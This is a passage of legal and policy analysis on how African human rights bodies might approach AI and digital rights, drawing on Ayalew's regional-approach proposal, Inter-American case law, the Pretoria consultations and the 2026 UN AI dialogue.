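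The 2025 submission on military AI has a wider scope. Dersso bases it on Article 23 of the Charter, which makes peace and security a right of peoples. He argues that states must therefore judge military AI by the harm and injustice it may cause, as well as by whether it leads to aggression between states. He asks for transparency when states develop or transfer such systems, accountability and redress for victims, and the sharing of technical knowledge so that poorer states can regulate them. He also includes the supply chain, because military AI depends on minerals such as cobalt and lithium, and Article 21 gives peoples the right to benefit from their natural resources. A system could therefore raise human rights problems when these minerals are mined, long before anyone uses it in a war. He calls for regulation but does not propose a ban.

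On civilian technology, the Commission has mostly ordered more texts. In July 2025 it assigned Topsy-Sonoo a one-year study of free expression and access to information in the digital era, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Initiates Study Preparatory to Updating Model Law on Access to Information*. The study is meant to lead to a revised model law with provisions that parliaments can copy, which goes a step beyond guidelines. According to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026), commissioners reviewed guidelines on data access in March 2026. The 2024 data resolution on Ayalew's list covers the same subject. The communiqués of the March, May and July sessions list no resolutions on AI, platforms or data governance. The closest resolution extends the deadline for a study on digital violence against women.

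In July 2026, ACHPR also reviewed draft guidelines on public interest content and on technology companies' responsibilities for information integrity. The drafts appear to carry out Resolutions 630 and 631 of 2025, which asked for guidelines but imposed no duties. The guidelines on companies would fill a gap in Resolution 473, but they would still be soft law, and the commissioners did not adopt them in July.

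## What Ayalew proposes for African human rights bodies

Ayalew's main proposal, in Part 2 of *Thinking globally, acting regionally* (2025), is that regional approaches to digital rights should have their own standing alongside the universal model that UN bodies apply. Most of the post concerns the Inter-American system, in which a commission and a court oversee human rights in the Americas. He does not return to Resolution 473 in the post, so applying the proposal to AI in Africa is an inference from his general argument.

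### Rights with a communal basis

According to Ayalew, the African and Inter-American systems share a communal view of rights that emphasizes social justice, collective rights and the duties people owe each other. The American Declaration of 1948 includes duties to vote, work and pay taxes, and Articles 28 and 29 of the African Charter set out duties to family, community and state. He adds that both commissions promote linguistic and cultural diversity.

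Free expression is his clearest example of what this changes. The Inter-American Court held in 1985 that the right protects both the speaker and society's interest in receiving information. Suppose a platform's algorithm deletes a video of soldiers beating protesters. Under the Inter-American reading, a court could weigh the public's loss separately from the loss to the person who posted it, while a purely individual reading would cover only the latter. In the preamble to Resolution 473, the African Commission expressed concern about such deletions.

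Ayalew calls regional approaches a "complement" to the universal model at the start of the post and an "alternative framework" near the end. A complement would start from UN norms and add to them, while an alternative could replace them. His evidence mostly supports treating regional approaches as a complement. For example, the UN Human Rights Council declared in 2012 that people have the same rights online as offline, and a year later the Inter-American Commission applied that idea to free expression.

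The right to be forgotten, which lets people have personal information deleted or removed from search results, is a better case for going further. The Inter-American Commission accepted in 2013 that people could sometimes demand deletion, but by 2017 it opposed the right in all but exceptional cases. It reasoned that Latin Americans had lived through dictatorships and armed conflict and wanted to remember what governments and armies had done. Ayalew finds this logical. An African body could likewise let its region's history shape how it applies the right to records of atrocities, though Ayalew doesn't work through an African example.

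### The right to informational self-determination

On 18 October 2023, the Inter-American Court decided a case about Colombia's José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective. Colombian intelligence had allegedly spied on the group's members and misused their personal information, some of which reportedly reached illegal armed groups. The Court recognised an autonomous right to informational self-determination, meaning a person's power to decide, in principle, how others collect, use and disclose their data. It derived this right from the rights to privacy, free expression (including access to information) and judicial protection in the American Convention on Human Rights.

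In their November 2025 post for EJIL:Talk!, Shany and Ayalew set out the five entitlements that the Court identified. People can:

- find out what data public authorities hold on them, where it came from, why they hold it, how long they will keep it and with whom they share it;
- have inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data corrected;
- have data erased if the authorities collected it unlawfully or no longer have grounds to keep it, unless erasure would infringe other rights;
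- object to processing that causes harm or breaks the rules;
- receive their data in a machine-readable format and have it transferred.

The market trader whose disability claim a ministry refused could use the first two. The trader could find out that the ministry's file had no record of earnings from the market, and demand that officials complete it. But correcting the file would not guarantee a new decision, and nothing in the list clearly obliges the ministry to explain how its system got from the file to a finding of fraud. Shany and Ayalew say that other new digital and AI rights must accompany this one.

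They defend the Court's method as "evolutionary, not revolutionary". Lawyers have long derived specific rights, such as the right not to be subjected to enforced disappearance, from general ones. This partly answers the worry about rights inflation, because a court using this method has to show where each new right comes from. They concede that universal acceptance is far from certain.

Shany and Ayalew also write in their EJIL:Talk! post that other international human rights bodies should consider following the Inter-American example and giving the right express legal effect. They do not name the African Commission or Court, but both are obvious candidates. The African Charter has no express right to privacy, which is part of the legal basis for the Inter-American approach. The Commission could instead rely on dignity in Article 5, the right to receive information in Article 9, and its own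 earlier view that other Charter rights imply privacy. It could do this in a general comment or in deciding a complaint.

The judgment is an awkward model for a communal approach. The Court grounded the right in human dignity and personal autonomy and described the individual as the "subject and end" of the legal order. Shany and Ayalew trace the idea to a 1983 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, and the Inter-American Court acknowledged that European influence. The case shows that a regional court can recognize new rights before the UN does, but not that those rights grow out of communal values. A defender of Ayalew could reply that the foreign idea was not imposed on the Court, which chose to adopt it and grounded it in its own treaty.

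### What experts suggested in Pretoria

African experts discussed new AI rights at a closed meeting on 15 July 2025. In *Pretoria Consultations*, Ayalew describes it as the last of four meetings on a possible international AI bill of human rights, after those in Oxford, Geneva and Harvard. An Oxford fellowship programme organised it with the Centre for Human Rights and the Global Center on AI Governance. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, so Ayalew reports participants' views without saying who held them. He does not say which of these views he shares.

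Participants suggested rights to:

- access AI technologies;
- control the data that AI systems use;
- algorithmic fairness and protection from bias;
- human decision-making and interaction;
- algorithmic transparency and explanation.

Some participants objected that existing treaties already contain similar principles. Others thought formal recognition would matter in African contexts, and someone proposed adding a right to protect mental integrity from AI manipulation. The last three items in the list closely match what the Commission asked of states in Resolution 473, but if they were rights, the trader could claim them.

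Several participants wanted to use Articles 27 and 28 of the Charter, which set out individuals' duties to society and to each other, to hold technology companies accountable. The Commission's study had proposed much the same, but the proposal still lacks a forum for claims against companies. A more established route is to complain that the state failed to control the company. In 2001 the Commission found that Nigeria had violated the Charter, partly by failing to protect the Ogoni people from damage by oil companies. A complainant could similarly argue that a government had failed to regulate an AI supplier, and the Commission would not need to decide whether the Charter's duties for individuals also apply to companies.

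Participants at the meeting disagreed about the form of new rules. Some wanted a binding instrument that would put human rights ahead of innovation, while those who preferred soft law thought it could still have moral and political influence. A few doubted that human rights law can deal with AI at all while democratic institutions and international cooperation are weakening. The African Commission can issue guidelines without settling this dispute, but its study is still unfinished, which shows that soft law can also take a long time.

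Opinions also differed on whether to regulate sector by sector or adopt one global framework to prevent inconsistent rules. A single framework would be hard to reconcile with Ayalew's conclusion in Part 2 that "one size does not fit all", unless regional bodies had room to interpret it.

### The UN dialogue of July 2026

A year after Pretoria, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to the EJIL: Talk! piece *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), which Ayalew wrote with José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns. They see the Dialogue as a place where participants can compare and contest national and regional approaches and, where appropriate, make them compatible. African bodies could therefore use it to present their standards.

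But the statements at Geneva fit poorly with Part 2's description of a Global South with its own vision of human rights. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes most African states, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. Ayalew and his co-authors conclude that a rights-based approach divides states. They think states are more likely to make real commitments on universal access to AI, combined with the ability to govern it.

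A bloc that large can include in a joint statement only what all its members will accept, so leaving a subject out doesn't mean they oppose it. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, human rights was also one of the four themes of the preparatory discussions. Still, the African Commission has to persuade African states' foreign ministries before it can influence the UN through those states.

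Global Network Initiative reports that participants in the Dialogue were also concerned about the growing fragmentation of AI governance across regions, which is an argument against regional approaches. If every region defines a right to an explanation differently, a supplier may build for the largest market and neglect the rest. Spiniello (2026) raises a related difficulty in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, asking how the African Union can influence rules while a few powers control infrastructure, agendas and concepts. Ayalew's proposal could help with the concepts and perhaps the agendas, but does little about the infrastructure.

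### Whether Africa has a distinct AI ethics

A communal approach needs content that lawyers and engineers can apply. The legal scholar Kinfe Yilma argues in *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025) that neither Ubuntu nor African AI policies have yet provided it. Yilma finds the account of African values in Resolution 473 relatively instructive but poorly formulated. The Commission lists a "communitarian ethos" separately from Ubuntu, although Ubuntu is itself communitarian. It also lists freedom from domination and discrimination, which people far outside Africa also value and international law already protects. Once the duplicate and the universal principles are removed, the list contains little that is specifically African.

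Yilma then looked for Ubuntu in the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English. Only Benin's reflects it, indirectly and without explaining how it applies to AI. Yilma admits that five is a small sample for 55 countries. It also leaves out the French-language strategies of Algeria and Senegal. But the African Union's continental strategy of July 2024 does not set out a distinct ethics either. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, explain that the Union prepared it mainly as an advocacy tool for UN negotiations. They also note that Ethiopia's draft AI law largely follows the approach of the EU's AI Act.

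This criticism applies less to Ayalew than to some writers, because in Part 2 he relies on treaty provisions about duties and social justice, not on Ubuntu. He still needs to explain what a communal right to an explanation would add to an ordinary one. For example, besides justifying a single refusal, the ministry might have to explain its system to an association of market traders and show how often it wrongly flags informal workers. Neither Ayalew nor the Commission has worked out anything that specific.

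Yilma also provides some evidence for Ayalew's claim that Africa leads on norms. The 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, a UN agency, includes the value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped draft the recommendation and later spoke at the open panel in Pretoria, has said this value was meant to incorporate Ubuntu, along with Buddhism and Taoism. Part 1 of Ayalew's post lacked such an example of an African idea reaching a global text. Yilma thinks UNESCO left the idea too general.

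Yilma proposes that African actors define African AI ethics and specify how its principles apply. Researchers have begun some of that work. In *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*, Whitehead (2026) reports on an effort by African and European organisations. But defining the ethics further may not be the most urgent need. In APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*, a participant in an internet governance course in Accra describes testing the continental strategy in a role-play exercise and finding strong commitments to human rights but few mechanisms to make them binding, funded or enforceable.

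### When governments invoke duties and values

Governments can also use duties and communal values to restrict rights. Article 27 of the Charter requires people to exercise their rights with due regard to collective security, morality and the common interest, and Article 29 includes a duty not to compromise the security of the state. A government could cite Article 27 against a blogger, even though the experts at Pretoria wanted to use it against technology companies.

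African governments have already invoked African values to pressure the Commission. In 2015 the African Union's Executive Council, which consists of ministers, cited those values when it asked the Commission to withdraw observer status from the Coalition of African Lesbians. The Commission did so in 2018. Anyone whose theory gives regional values more authority therefore has to specify who interprets them.

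Ayalew does not discuss this danger directly in Part 2, but some of his examples suggest a reply. He cites the Inter-American Commission's criticism of Venezuela for cutting off the internet after elections, and its position that states must not block access for political or discriminatory reasons. In the debate on the right to be forgotten, the Commission used the region's history to defend public access to information about government and military activity. In both cases, a body separate from the government interpreted regional standards in a way that limited state power. Ayalew would have a good answer to the objection if he added a rule that communal values can extend universal rights but never justify restricting them, though he would then have to accept the word "complement" and give up much of what "alternative" implies.

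His work on online speech shows a similar tension. Ayalew (2021) wrote about digital authoritarianism under African human rights law and urged platforms to base content moderation on human rights. By August 2025, he was sharing his article *A third-world critique of the international human rights-based approach to content moderation*, which starts from the failure of moderation in the Global South. His book on balancing free expression and privacy is due in 2027, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew* page. In it, he will probably have to say when one right may limit another.

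### Getting a case to court

The African Court could do for Africa what the Inter-American Court did in 2023, but individuals and non-governmental organisations can bring a case directly only if the state concerned has made a separate declaration allowing it. Few states have made one, and five have withdrawn theirs.

This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because individuals cannot take cases directly to the Inter-American Court either. The Inter-American Commission receives their complaints and refers some to the Court, as it did with the Colombian lawyers' case. The African Commission can also refer cases to the African Court, but it rarely has. If Ayalew wants African judges to develop new digital rights, referring more cases would be one of the most practical steps he could ask the Commission to take.

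Ayalew comes closest to replying in a 2022 post with Nyinevi, which describes sub-regional courts as a third layer of protection alongside national mechanisms and the African Charter system. The ECOWAS court is the most useful of these to a claimant because individuals can sue there without first going through national courts. If the trader lived in Nigeria, that court could hear a case against the ministry. A trader in Mali no longer has this option because Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025.
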